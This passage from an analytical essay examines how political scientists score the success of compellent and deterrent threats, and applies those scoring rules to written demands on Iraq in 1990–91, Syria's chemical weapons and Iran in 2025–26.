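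Sechser also excludes threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and threats without an explicit demand. He does not require a deadline, and he finds that compellent threats rarely state one because leaders like to keep their options open. This finding counts against Schelling's rule, at least as a description of what governments do. None of the dataset's eleven variables records a deadline or how long compliance lasted.

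### Compliance with and without force

Sechser scores voluntary compliance in each episode as full if the target met the main substance of the demands, partial if it met some of them, and none otherwise. A separate variable, which he calls compulsion, records how much the challenger got by using force. Iraq's refusal to leave Kuwait in 1990 counts as non-compliance, and its expulsion the next year as compulsion. Two more variables record whether the challenger used violence at all and whether the target suffered at least 100 deaths. Sechser used a death toll rather than judging whether the force was merely symbolic, because other researchers could not have replicated that judgement.

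Compliance also has to result from the threat. In 1979, Iran rejected American demands to release the embassy hostages. It released them in 1981, after the threat of force had faded, so Sechser does not count the release as a success.

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent, including cases in which the challenger used force. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) use the same data but count a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not need force. Their success rate is a little over 30 percent. Some of the drop may come from counting each challenger separately, which turns 210 episodes into 242 pairs of states. For example, the demand that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo appears three times in their list of failures, under France, Britain and the United States.

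They also try two looser rules. One allows force as long as the target suffers fewer than 100 deaths, and the other also accepts compliance with only some of the demands. Allowing limited force raises the number of successes by nuclear-armed states from ten to twelve. One of the two additions is the Soviet demand in 1968 that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms, which it did after Soviet troops had invaded. Sechser's 2011 article and the rule allowing limited force both count this as a success, while the strict 2017 rule counts it as a failure. A planner scored by either of the first two could get full credit for an invasion if few people resisted.

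The middle score is coarse. In the valley, "partial compliance" would apply whether Red withdrew one unit or nine. "Main substance" also leaves room for judgement. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear-armed states omits the Cuban missile crisis, so they evidently count it as full compliance despite the weeks of argument over the bombers.

Still, these rules are far better than using a general list of crises. The widely used International Crisis Behavior dataset records the Congo hostage crisis of 1964 as an American victory over the Soviet Union, because Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued the hostages and Moscow objected. The United States had demanded nothing of Moscow. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an estimate that about 85 percent of the observations in that dataset contain no coercive threat at all. A program trained on it would learn to count victories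 by brute force as successes, along with some victories over states that were only bystanders.

### Thirty-four successes, or two

*What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett 1984) contains the best-known deterrence data, a list of 54 cases that Huth and Russett later revised to 58. All are cases of extended immediate deterrence. "Extended" means the defender is protecting a third state, and "immediate" means the challenger has already made a threat or moved troops. The list therefore excludes general deterrence, which keeps a state from making a challenge in the first place.

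Huth and Russett count deterrence as a success if the challenger did not use force that caused more than roughly 200 deaths and won no substantial concessions by threatening force. Fearon (2002) reports in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that deterrence succeeded by this rule in 34 of the 58 cases, or 59 percent.

The threshold works like Blue's allowance of three unit-days, except that it counts deaths instead of time. In 1970 Syria sent forces into Jordan and Israel threatened to intervene. Huth and Russett score Israel's threat as a deterrence success because deaths in the fighting stayed below the threshold. The threshold also determines whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence. They dropped some cases from the earlier list after learning that the defender made its threat only after deaths had passed the threshold, which made it an attempt at compellence.

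Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed the same material and reached a very different result. By Fearon's account, they examined 67 cases from the two versions of the list, rejected 53, set a few aside for lack of evidence, and accepted ten. They looked for evidence that the challenger had seriously intended to attack and that the defender had seriously intended to resist, and mostly did not find it. For instance, they saw no sign that the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey in 1947. Among the ten accepted cases they found at most two successes: the American threat that stopped Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, and Egypt's attempt to keep Israel from attacking Syria in 1967.

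Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, rejected the recoding. They agreed that intentions matter, but objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for inferring them that a coder could apply without knowing the outcome. For some cases, the documents needed to infer intentions don't exist. Huth and Russett had relied on what governments said and where they put their troops. For the Turkish crisis of 1946, they used British intelligence reports on Soviet movements. They also argued that keeping only the most determined challengers biases the sample, and that their own findings about what makes deterrence work survived the criticism. They rejected the two successes as well, which leaves none if both sides' objections are accepted. The American threat over Cyprus was to cut off aid, not to fight, and Egypt's success lasted a week.

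Lebow and Stein reclassified eight encounters from the data as compellence by the defender. Five of these succeeded and three failed, a success rate of 63 percent, compared with 20 percent for deterrence in their recoding. Eight cases are far too few to support a general claim, particularly when they come from a list assembled to study deterrence. Huth and Russett replied that four of the eight involved deterrence as well, and that in a fifth, over Laos in 1961, the United States had made no military threat against the Soviet Union.

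The Syrian intervention is one of the eight. Lebow and Stein say that Israel and the United States compelled Syria to halt an attack, whereas Huth and Russett say that Israel deterred one. Both pairs think the threat worked, but they disagree about whether the forbidden act was entering Jordan or killing a certain number of people there. Blue has to answer the same question about its valley before it can score anything.

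Fearon thinks that more careful coding would not have ended the dispute, because the theory both sides relied on has no place for bargaining. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France hinted at war but also gave Hitler the Sudetenland, and he called off an attack on Czechoslovakia that he had wanted to make. Huth and Russett coded this as a failure, while Lebow and Stein first called it a partial success and later a failure. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which introduces another dataset for 1895 to 1985, adds compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. Compromise is deterrence's counterpart to partial compliance, and it raises the same problem of deciding how much a defender can concede before the outcome counts as a failure.

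Munich also shows why the scoring date matters. Germany occupied most of the remaining Czech lands in March 1939, so a verdict of success the previous October would have held for less than six months. Blechman and Kaplan's *Force without War* (1978), a study of American uses of armed force for political ends, addresses this problem by scoring attempts to compel and to deter at two dates. The second date serves the same purpose as Blue's hold period. But it also makes the outcome harder to attribute to the threat, because other causes have had longer to act. If Red's units return to the valley three years after they left, the reason may be a new government in Red's capital rather than a weakness in the original threat.

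### Comparing the rates

| Source and aim | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser, compellence | Full compliance, with or without force | 87 of 210 (41%) |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, compellence | Every demand met and no force needed | A little over 30% |
| Huth and Russett, deterrence | No attack above the threshold and no major concession | 34 of 58 (59%) |
| Lebow and Stein, deterrence | The same, but only where both sides seriously meant to fight | At most 2 of 10 (20%) |

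Sechser compares his 41 percent success rate for compellent threats with Huth and Russett's 59 percent for deterrence and the 50 percent in Vesna Danilovic's study of great powers. He tentatively concludes that compellent threats seem less likely to work. The table supports this conclusion only if Huth and Russett's reading of the deterrence cases is right. The other reading differs from theirs by 39 percentage points, about twice the gap between their rate and Sechser's.

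In an earlier study, Walter Petersen collected compellent and deterrent threats and found that the deterrent ones succeeded more often. Sechser distrusts the comparison because Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat. The surprise attack on Israel in 1973 therefore counts as one, although Egypt and Syria had made no compellent demand beforehand.

### Which threats governments make

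Even with perfect coding, the rates would describe only the threats that governments chose to make. Fearon explains how this can reverse a relationship in the data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two regions has 100 states that might challenge a defender. In each region, 80 are opportunists who will back off if the defender answers with a threat, and 20 are determined and will attack anyway. The defender looks weak in one region and strong in the other.

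| | Defender looks weak | Defender looks strong |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who make a challenge | 60 | 5 |
| Determined states that make a challenge | 20 | 15 |
| Challenges that the defender's threat stops | 60 of 80 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Attacks | 20 | 15 |

The strong-looking defender faces fewer challenges and fewer attacks. But a dataset of immediate deterrence contains only the challenges, so in that dataset threats would work three times as often for the weak-looking defender. It would omit the 80 states that the strong-looking defender deterred without a crisis. Fearon's point applies to comparisons across cases, and in any single crisis a more believable threat should still be more likely to work.

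Fearon sees this pattern in two German challenges. In 1914 German leaders put the odds of Russian intervention at about even, accepted the risk, and were not deterred when Russia mobilised. In 1902 and 1903 they used gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela, expecting no American resistance, but agreed to arbitration when the US Navy gathered in the Caribbean, even though it was doubtful that Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. Fearon's earlier statistical test on Huth and Russett's cases, published in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), gave mostly favourable results. Alliances and geographical closeness, which make a defender more likely to fight, were both associated with the failure of immediate deterrence. Trade didn't fit, since it was associated with both the defender fighting and deterrence succeeding.

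Lebow and Stein's low rate may partly reflect their standards, because they kept only the challengers who seriously meant to attack, and those were the least likely to stop.

Compellent threats have a selection problem of their own, because the challenger chooses how much to demand. If Blue demands that three of Red's units leave and has an 80 percent chance of success, it can expect 2.4 departures. If it demands that all ten leave and has a 40 percent chance, it can expect four, even though the demand is more likely to fail. The political-science blog Duck of Minerva argues more generally that success rates reveal little about coercive power unless one accounts for the size of the demands.

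This may help to explain an odd result in Sechser's data. Challengers that outspent their targets on armed forces succeeded in 36 percent of episodes, while those that spent less succeeded in 60 percent. Perhaps strong states demand more. Sechser prefers the explanation that giving way to a strong state is more dangerous because it may make further demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear-armed states demand more and found that 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states. That is evidence against the first explanation, but the categories are broad, and "territory" includes both a few Indian outposts in Kashmir and the Falkland Islands.

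Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that the debate about nuclear compellence has neglected selection. They separate crises that the target could have avoided from threats that took it by surprise. States that enter an avoidable crisis have already taken each other's weapons into account, so the crises that still occur are between well-matched states, and nobody can predict the winner. After a surprise, the balance of nuclear forces should matter. Their 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figure is 20 percent, but it covers all compellent threats by nuclear-armed challengers, including those in which nobody mentioned nuclear weapons.

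The dispute between allies over Greenland shows how much the choice of rule still matters. Before taking office in 2025, Donald Trump said that the United States needed to "own" Greenland and did not rule out military force or economic coercion. In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that allows a larger American military presence on the island. *Does Coercion Work as a Tool of Statecraft?* (Deni 2026) uses the case to introduce its argument that coercing allies may be less futile, and cause less ill will, than people assume. The coercion failed if the demand was ownership but succeeded if any gain counts, although Denmark might have granted some or all of the extra presence without being threatened. If Danish resentment later harms the United States, none of the four rules in the earlier table would subtract that harm from the score.

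### Hard to achieve and hard to specify

A low success rate means that an objective is hard to achieve, but it may still be easy to specify. The American demands for the release of the crew of the *Pueblo* in 1968 and of the embassy hostages in 1979 were very clear, since anybody could count the prisoners, yet Sechser and Fuhrmann list both as failures. The demand in the Cuban missile crisis succeeded even though the two governments could not agree on what it covered.

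Sechser's data are especially unsuited to measuring how hard it is to specify a demand, because he left out every threat without an explicit one. He had a good reason, since a vague threat may fail only because the target misunderstood it. But if a government couldn't work out what to demand, as Schelling suspected of the United States over North Vietnam, its threats might never enter the dataset.

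Disagreement between coders is a better measure of how hard success is to code, and by that measure deterrence is harder than compellence. To identify deterrence successes, Huth and Russett and their critics had to decide what a challenger would have done without the threat, and they agreed on only a small fraction of the cases. Sechser thinks this problem is milder for compellence, because a state is unlikely to demand something that the target was about to give up anyway, and he knows of no such case in his data. The contrast remains tentative until equally hostile critics have recoded his 210 episodes.

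## Three crises read as written objectives: Kuwait, Syria and Iran

A planner, unlike the people who coded those datasets, would have to score a demand in its original wording, on a particular day, using only the evidence available by then. The demands on Iraq in 1990, Syria in 2013 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 can be scored in nearly this way, because most of the texts are public and the dates are well known.

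### Kuwait: the resolution

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The same day, the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 660 that Iraq immediately and unconditionally withdraw all its forces to where they had been on 1 August. This is an unusually good success condition because it refers to positions that existed on a known date, so nobody had to negotiate how far Iraq should withdraw.

On 29 November, the UN Security Council (1990) set a deadline in Resolution 678, giving Iraq "one final opportunity" to comply with Resolution 660 and the ten later resolutions on the crisis. Unless Iraq fully implemented them on or before 15 January 1991, states working with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to implement them and to restore peace and security in the area.

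Because of the word "fully", partial compliance did not count. In December Iraq released the foreigners it was holding hostage, as one of the resolutions required, but got no relief in return. The stopping rule was weaker than the rest because "peace and security in the area" has no test and no end date. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited Resolution 678 as part of their legal case for invading Iraq.

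On 16 January 1991 the hostages were free but the Iraqi army was still in Kuwait, so a planner using an all-or-nothing rule would have scored the resolution as a failure. By 28 February, when the coalition stopped fighting, the Iraqi army was out of Kuwait, and the planner could have recorded the main demand as met. Both verdicts fit the resolution's text. Resolution 678 both threatened and authorised force, so a planner scored on whether states had implemented the resolutions would get the same credit for a war as for a successful threat.

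The United States separated coercion from brute force by requiring a person to certify the change from one to the other. Congress had authorised force only if the president first determined that peaceful means had failed and would continue to fail. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Persian Gulf Conflict*, Bush (1991) stated that such means "had not and would not compel" Iraq to withdraw unconditionally. A planner's objective could likewise require a named official to declare in writing that coercion has failed before coercion ends and brute force becomes an option.

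By then Bush had already softened the deadline. Three days before it expired, he conceded that Iraq could hardly comply in full by the 15th, but said that a large-scale withdrawal starting at once might still avert war. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*. In effect he had replaced "out by 15 January" with "visibly leaving by 15 January", a milestone that an engineer splitting the goal would have included from the start. If a planner's objective had been the text of the resolution, somebody would have had to update it to reflect the change.

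### Kuwait: the letter

Bush also wrote directly to Saddam Hussein, in a letter dated 5 January. The letter is the closest thing on record to a controlled comparison of compellent and deterrent threats, because Bush made both to the same target in one document.

The compellent part of Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait completely and without condition, or "lose more than Kuwait". Time's *Excerpts from the President's letter to Saddam Hussein* also includes an assurance that if Iraq fully complied, it could rejoin the international community and its armed forces would escape destruction. The deterrent part, in the copy at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, ruled out Iraq's use of chemical or biological weapons and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. It also held Saddam directly responsible for terrorism against any member of the coalition, and warned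 that "you and your country will pay a terrible price" if he ordered such acts.

It isn't certain when the letter arrived. At a meeting in Geneva on 9 January, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to carry it to Baghdad, and Iraq's ambassador in Washington also refused, as Bush (1991) told reporters in *The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis*. The White House published the text three days later. Anyone calculating a deadline from the day the target receives the demand would have had several days to choose from, all close to the 15th.

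| What the letter asked for | Kind of threat | State of affairs on 28 February 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, unconditional withdrawal | Compellence | Iraqi troops had left, after a six-week war |
| No chemical or biological weapons | Deterrence | Iraq had used none against the coalition |
| No destruction of the oil fields | Deterrence | Iraq had set more than 600 wells on fire |
| No terrorism against the coalition | Deterrence | A few attempts, including a bomb in Manila that killed one of the men carrying it |

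Judged on wording alone, the deterrent items are better than the compellent ones. None of them needed a deadline, a hold period or an agreed pace. A planner could have recorded the failure to deter damage to the oil fields on the day the first wells burned. The item on terrorism is the worst drafted of the three, because a scorer would have to determine whether Baghdad was behind each bomb and decide whether a bungled attempt counts.

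It is hard to say why the threat over chemical weapons worked, if it did. Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former head of Iraq's military intelligence, later said that Iraq had feared nuclear retaliation. Iraq may also have kept the weapons back as a last defence of the regime, or lost the ability to use them once coalition aircraft had cut its troops off from their supplies. A planner would score a full success for deterrence under all three explanations.

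The same threat of a "terrible price" covered the oil fields but failed there, probably because Iraq was already being punished. When its soldiers set most of the fires in February, Iraq had been under bombardment for weeks and was about to lose Kuwait whatever it did. Burning the wells added little to the punishment it expected, while chemical attacks could still have brought something much worse, such as a nuclear strike or a march on Baghdad. Pauly found the same problem in South Africa, where the punishment no longer depended on the particular act. This problem can make a prohibition fail as easily as a demand.

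National Security Directive 54, which Bush signed on 15 January, set out the American war aims and provided that replacing Iraq's leadership would become an explicit objective if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq destroyed the oil fields, but Bush stopped the war after a hundred hours of ground fighting, with Saddam still in power. A planner working from the directive would have started planning an advance on Baghdad. That may or may not have led to a better outcome, but Bush could decide that he no longer meant what he had signed, whereas an automatic rule would have applied it anyway.

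From 18 January, Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities, hoping to draw Israel into the war and break up the coalition. None of the letter's three prohibitions clearly covered these attacks, because Israel was not a coalition member and the missiles carried conventional explosives. A planner scored on the letter's terms could therefore have ignored the Iraqi action that worried Washington most.

### Kuwait: seven days or twenty-one

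In February the argument turned to how fast Iraq could leave. On the 22nd, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw over 21 days, starting the day after a ceasefire, and to leave Kuwait City in the first four. Washington replied with an ultimatum. Iraq had to begin a large-scale withdrawal by noon, New York time, on Saturday the 23rd, leave Kuwait City within 48 hours and leave the rest of Kuwait within a week.

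If Iraq had started that Saturday, the American schedule would have ended on 2 March and the Soviet one on 16 March. Resolutions 660 and 678 could not settle which schedule was right, because the first required withdrawal "immediately" and the second set a deadline that had passed five weeks earlier. The White House argued that a week was ample because the invasion had taken only hours. But an army withdrawing under threat, with its bridges and fuel depots bombed, may well need longer than it took to invade. A one-week deadline would probably have forced Iraq to abandon much of its heavy equipment, which the coalition wanted out of Saddam's hands anyway.

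The two sides disagreed about *r*, the valley example's symbol for the time the target needs to comply, and each had a reason to skew its estimate. They also disagreed about the order of events. The Soviet plan put the ceasefire first, while the Americans offered only to hold their fire against forces that withdrew on the American schedule. The Americans also rejected the Soviet plan's provision that the Council's resolutions would lapse once Iraq had withdrawn.

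The deadline of noon on Saturday passed, and the ground offensive began a few hours before dawn on Sunday, Kuwaiti time. On 26 February Baghdad radio announced that Iraqi forces were withdrawing, and Saddam said they would be out that day. Bush answered that they were retreating in defeat, and coalition aircraft kept attacking columns on the roads north. If a planner's score rose as Iraqi units left Kuwait, it would have counted this retreat as evidence that the demand was working, even though the soldiers were fleeing a battle. To distinguish withdrawal from flight, the planner would have needed a rule about what Iraq's government had accepted. Baghdad accepted all twelve UN resolutions on the 27th.

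### Syria: from a red line to a timetable

The American threat over Syria's chemical weapons began as deterrence. In August 2012 President Obama said that "a red line for us" would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. Like Kennedy's warning about Cuba, the statement identified the weapons without naming the punishment, and its threshold was loose. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and it promised the rebels more support in response. On 21 August, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead and blamed President Assad's forces, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

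By the American account, deterrence had failed, and Obama prepared air strikes, then decided to ask Congress first. On 9 September a reporter asked his secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that it couldn't be done. Russia took up the suggestion, which became the most successful compellent demand of the Syrian war, and five days later the two governments had a written framework.

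The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them, turned the framework into a timetable on 27 September. The Security Council made it binding the same day in Resolution 2118. As an objective it is far better written than the red line:

- **Success condition:** Syria eliminates all its chemical weapons, material and equipment, and OPCW inspectors verify this.
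- **Deadline:** the first half of 2014, with earlier dates for particular steps, such as destroying the production equipment by 1 November 2013.
- **Partial compliance:** the Council would "impose measures" for non-compliance, but that needed another vote, in which Russia had a veto.
- **Stopping rule:** none for the obligation itself, because Syria had to join the chemical weapons treaty, and its ban has no end.

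With the last item, the objective changed from compellence back to deterrence. Once the weapons were gone, Syria was supposed never to make or use any again, and the red line remained in force alongside the timetable.

Syria put its declared production equipment out of action by 31 October, a day early, but then fell behind on removing its chemicals. The most dangerous were due to leave the country by 31 December and nearly all the rest by 5 February 2014, yet only about 4 percent had gone by the end of January. Syria said that the roads to the port were unsafe and asked for more equipment, while the United States accused it of stalling. A proportional score of 0.04 could not have shown which of them was right. The later shipments don't show it either, because pressure increased and security improved in the same spring. The last of the declared chemicals, which totaled about 1,300 tonnes,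 left on 23 June.

On 30 June 2014, whether Syria had met the planner's objective depended on whether the objective said *removed* or *eliminated*. Syria had removed the declared chemicals, but not all of them had been eliminated. An American ship was about to start neutralising the most dangerous ones in the Mediterranean, and the destruction of the declared stockpile took until January 2016. Most of that delay was outside Syria's control, so a planner that tightened sanctions in July over the missed deadline would have punished Syria for work that other countries had yet to finish.

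### Syria: success for how long?

Whether the objective was met then depends on which condition had to hold and for how long. The table measures the hold period from 30 June 2014 and counts only attacks that United Nations or OPCW investigators later attributed to the Syrian government, which denied all of them.

| What had to remain true | Six months | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
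| The declared chemicals stay out of Syria | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| The government makes no attack with sarin | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed in March 2017 |
| The government makes no chemical attack at all | Succeeded | Failed in March 2015 | Failed in March 2015 |

The attacks of March 2015 used chlorine. Syria didn't have to declare chlorine, because it has ordinary industrial uses, but the treaty forbids using it as a weapon. The table also changes if the count starts from the resolution instead of the deadline. The bottom row then fails within seven months, because of another chlorine attack, on the town of Talmenes in April 2014, that investigators attributed to the government. The ships were still loading at the time.

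These verdicts also came after a planner would have needed them. The investigators first named the Syrian government in August 2016. A planner checking the two-year result that June would have found credible reports of chlorine attacks but no official finding about who was responsible. It could have waited, at the risk of letting attacks go unanswered, or acted on its own estimate. An objective with a hold period therefore also needs to specify how much time investigators have to find out what happened, which the valley example did not do.

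Sarin was used again in March 2017 at Ltamenah and in April at Khan Shaykhun, where it killed dozens of people. President Trump responded with 59 cruise missiles. A year later, after chlorine killed 43 people at Douma by the OPCW's count, the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France. Russia and Syria maintained that the attacks at Khan Shaykhun and Douma were staged.

The weakness of the table's top row is that it never fails, because it covers only what Syria declared. Inspectors had doubted the declaration almost from the start. Syria amended it repeatedly, and when Assad's government fell in December 2024, most of the questions the OPCW had raised about it were still open. With the new government's cooperation, OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025, including places Assad's government had never declared. The OPCW estimated that more than a hundred locations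 might have been involved in the old programme, several times the number Assad had admitted to. Some of the evidence may have been destroyed when Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of his fall.

The 2014 finding that all the declared chemicals had gone was true and remained true, but it did not establish whether Syria had any undeclared chemicals left. A better condition would have required inspectors to account for everything Syria was known to have made or bought. However, no country could have met this condition by June 2014, and a deadline that Syria was certain to miss would have given it less reason to ship the 1,300 tonnes. Shipping those chemicals out was a large result because they could no longer kill anybody, yet an all-or-nothing rule would score the objective at zero.

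### Iran, 2025: sixty days

In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and gave Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. The White House did not publish the letter, but according to the Emirati political scientist Abdulkhaleq Abdullah, its demands were that Iran dismantle its nuclear programme, stop enriching uranium and end its support for armed groups abroad. But the American position was less settled. In April the envoy Steve Witkoff suggested that Iran might be allowed to enrich uranium to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 agreement, and a day later he called for an end to enrichment.

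An Iranian outlet reported that Iran had offered to lower its uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent temporarily in return for access to frozen funds and permission to export oil. This was a promising opening bid if the American objective was a deal within 60 days, but useless if the objective was an end to enrichment. With no public text, Iran could not be sure which objective it faced, and a planner on the American side might not have been sure either.

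The talks opened on 12 April. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, 62 days later and two days before the next round of talks. Trump pointed out that day that his 60-day deadline had passed. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. If a planner had been scored on the number of centrifuges running, its score would have improved sharply, entirely because of brute force. The bombing did not settle the question of Iran's enriched uranium, and the two governments were still arguing about it seventeen months later.

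### Iran, 2026: opening the strait

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, and their opening strikes killed Khamenei. Iran responded by blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil. Trump answered with a textbook demand. Bloomberg Government's *Trump and Iran Hurl War Threats With Hormuz Crisis Building* (2026) reports that at 7:44 p.m. New York time on 21 March he gave Iran 48 hours "from this exact point in time" to open the strait fully and "without threat". If Iran did not comply, the United States would destroy its power plants, starting with the largest.

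The deadline could hardly have been more exact, but it lasted less than two days. The table uses the dates in a Fox News timeline.

| Date | What Trump announced | New deadline (Eastern Time) | Iran's position at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Open the strait or lose the power plants | 23 March, 7:44 p.m. | The strait is open to everyone except Iran's enemies |
| 23 March | A five-day delay, citing "productive" talks | About 27 March | No talks are taking place; neutral ships may pass in coordination with Iran |
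| 26 March | A ten-day pause, at Iran's request | 6 April, 8 p.m. | It rejects a 15-point American proposal and makes demands of its own |
| 5 April | Strikes on power plants and bridges on Tuesday | 7 April, 8 p.m. | It puts forward a ten-point plan |
| 7 April | A two-week ceasefire, if the strait opens | None for the opening | Ships may pass in coordination with its armed forces |

The two governments disagreed about basic facts. Trump said Iran had asked for the pause in March. Iranian officials denied that they were negotiating, although RFE/RL (2026) reported that Iran admitted to reviewing the American proposal. The ceasefire came less than two hours before the last deadline, according to Fortune (2026), and Trump presented it as conditional on the "complete, immediate, and safe" opening of the strait. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the United States had accepted Iran's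 ten points as the basis for talks, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Trump had called them only a "workable basis on which to negotiate".

Three extensions in about two weeks must have affected what Iran expected of the next deadline. Observers could learn very little from them about whether the threat was working, because Iran was making threats as well. Michigan Public's *Iran threatens strikes on Gulf power plants* (2026) reports that on 23 March Iran's Defence Council promised a "decisive and devastating response" to any attack on the country's energy plants and said Iran would mine the Gulf's sea lanes if its coast were attacked. Trump put off the strikes the same day. A planner in Tehran could have scored the delay as a deterrent success and one in Washington as progress towards compellence, but each would have been guessing at the other side's reasons.

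"Fully open" could mean at least three things: that Iran declared the strait open, that ships went through in their usual numbers, or that they went through without asking Iran or paying it. In late March the Arab Gulf states said that Iran was charging ships for safe passage (CP24, 2026). A planner counting ships would have given Iran some credit for each one that paid, but Trump treated the tolls as a new offence. On 12 April he announced a naval blockade, complained that Iran had still not let everybody through, and ordered the navy to stop any vessel that had paid Iran. The number of ships also depends on owners and insurers, who may stay away long after a government says the strait is safe.

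Five days later, a planner that judged compliance by declarations would have recorded complete success. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, declared the strait "completely open" for the length of a ten-day truce in Lebanon, and Trump thanked Iran for opening it. The American blockade stayed in place, however (The Dallas Express, 2026). The following week, an Iranian news agency said that the Revolutionary Guards had seized two ships, the first seizures of the war. The demand would therefore have counted as met with a hold period of three days, but not with one of a week. Because Iran had tied its promise to the truce, it had never offered to keep the strait open for longer than ten days.

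A planner's score also depends on the starting point from which it is measured. Ships were passing freely on 27 February. McCallion (2026), in *Time To Abandon Coercion As America's Default Strategy*, an opinion piece against the war, points out that Iran closed the strait only after the attack, and that Washington turned to demanding its reopening after larger demands, such as a change of regime, had failed. Whatever one thinks of the war, a planner that gets credit for reopening the strait and loses nothing for the closure scores better by provoking a crisis and then partly undoing it than by leaving the strait alone.

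### The Islamabad memorandum

The two presidents signed a much more careful text on 17 June, after Pakistan mediated. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) gives all 14 paragraphs. The agreement binds both sides, but it contains the American demands in a form that a planner could try to score.

Its dates are clear. The United States would start lifting the blockade at once and finish within 30 days. Shipping through the strait would resume immediately and return to normal within the same 30 days. The two sides had at most 60 days to reach a final deal, extendable by mutual consent. Talks on the remaining issues would begin only once both sides had started to act on the ceasefire, the blockade, the strait and the release of Iranian oil and money.

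The success condition for the strait is weaker. Iran promised to arrange safe passage "using its best efforts", so it might not be in breach if it tried and failed to clear mines. Ships would pay nothing "for 60 days only", which suggests that they might have to pay after that. The memorandum left the strait's future administration to talks between Iran and Oman.

A proportional rule covered partial compliance. During the 30 days, shipping would be "in proportion to the numbers of pre-war traffic being restored" by Iran. This most likely meant that the United States would let ships reach Iranian ports at the same rate as Iran let ships through the strait. If Iran restored 40 percent of the pre-war traffic, it would get 40 percent of its own trade back. This rule protects both sides against being cheated, but it is also fully satisfied if each government waits for the other to move and both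 numbers stay at zero.

It also matters which ships count towards restored traffic. The Associated Press' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026) reports that a week after the signing, Iran began firing on vessels using a route along Oman's coast, which the American military oversaw and which avoided Iranian control. It adds that the United States then struck Iran, and that Iran based its claim to control the waterway on the clause about its role. By the American reading, more ships on the Omani route meant that the strait was opening, but by the Iranian reading this traffic was not "being restored" by Iran and undermined the authority that the memorandum had recognised. AsiaOne's *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that on 1 July negotiators in Doha were again discussing issues that both sides had called settled two weeks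 before.

After the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, Washington made a new demand with a new kind of success condition. Israel National News' *New ultimatum* (2026) reported that Iran had until Saturday 11 July to declare publicly that the strait was open and pledge to stop firing on commercial ships. A declaration is easy to observe, and Iran could have made this one within hours, so the short deadline was at least fair. But Iran had made a similar declaration in April and seized ships the week after. Iran would also have lost considerable face by repeating it publicly under an ultimatum, and the declaration would have done little to protect tankers. The fighting grew worse over the following week.

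A planner that scored the memorandum on 18 June would have found a signed text, a halt to the fighting and both timetables running. When the 60 days ended on 17 August, the strait and the blockade were unresolved, and the Associated Press saw no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun. Yet the agreement had not formally ended. *Hopes for US-Iran diplomacy still alive as fighting intensifies* (Finley, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) cites officials in the region who said that in mid-July neither side had told Pakistan it was withdrawing. A program that checked whether the agreement was in force could therefore have returned "yes" during an air campaign.

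### Iran since August

After the deadline passed, Trump gave up on deadlines. He said in late August that he had "no time schedule" for ending the conflict, according to Naharnet's *Faltering diplomatic efforts to end Iran war continue* (2026). A blockade, like Truman's embargo, can work without a deadline. But unlike that embargo, the contest over the strait has also been expensive for the side applying the pressure, and nobody has published a point at which the United States would stop.

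The nuclear demand has kept changing. Al-Monitor's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* (2026) reports that, before the memorandum, Israel said Trump had promised that any agreement would strip Iran of its enriched uranium, while Iran's official news agency said this was not under discussion. The text the presidents signed set a minimum of diluting the uranium inside Iran, under international supervision. Dominican Republic Post's *US sets new demands for Iran deal* (2026) reports that in October Vice President Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's capacity to enrich. A planner would need a number for "meaningful" to score whether Iran had met that demand.

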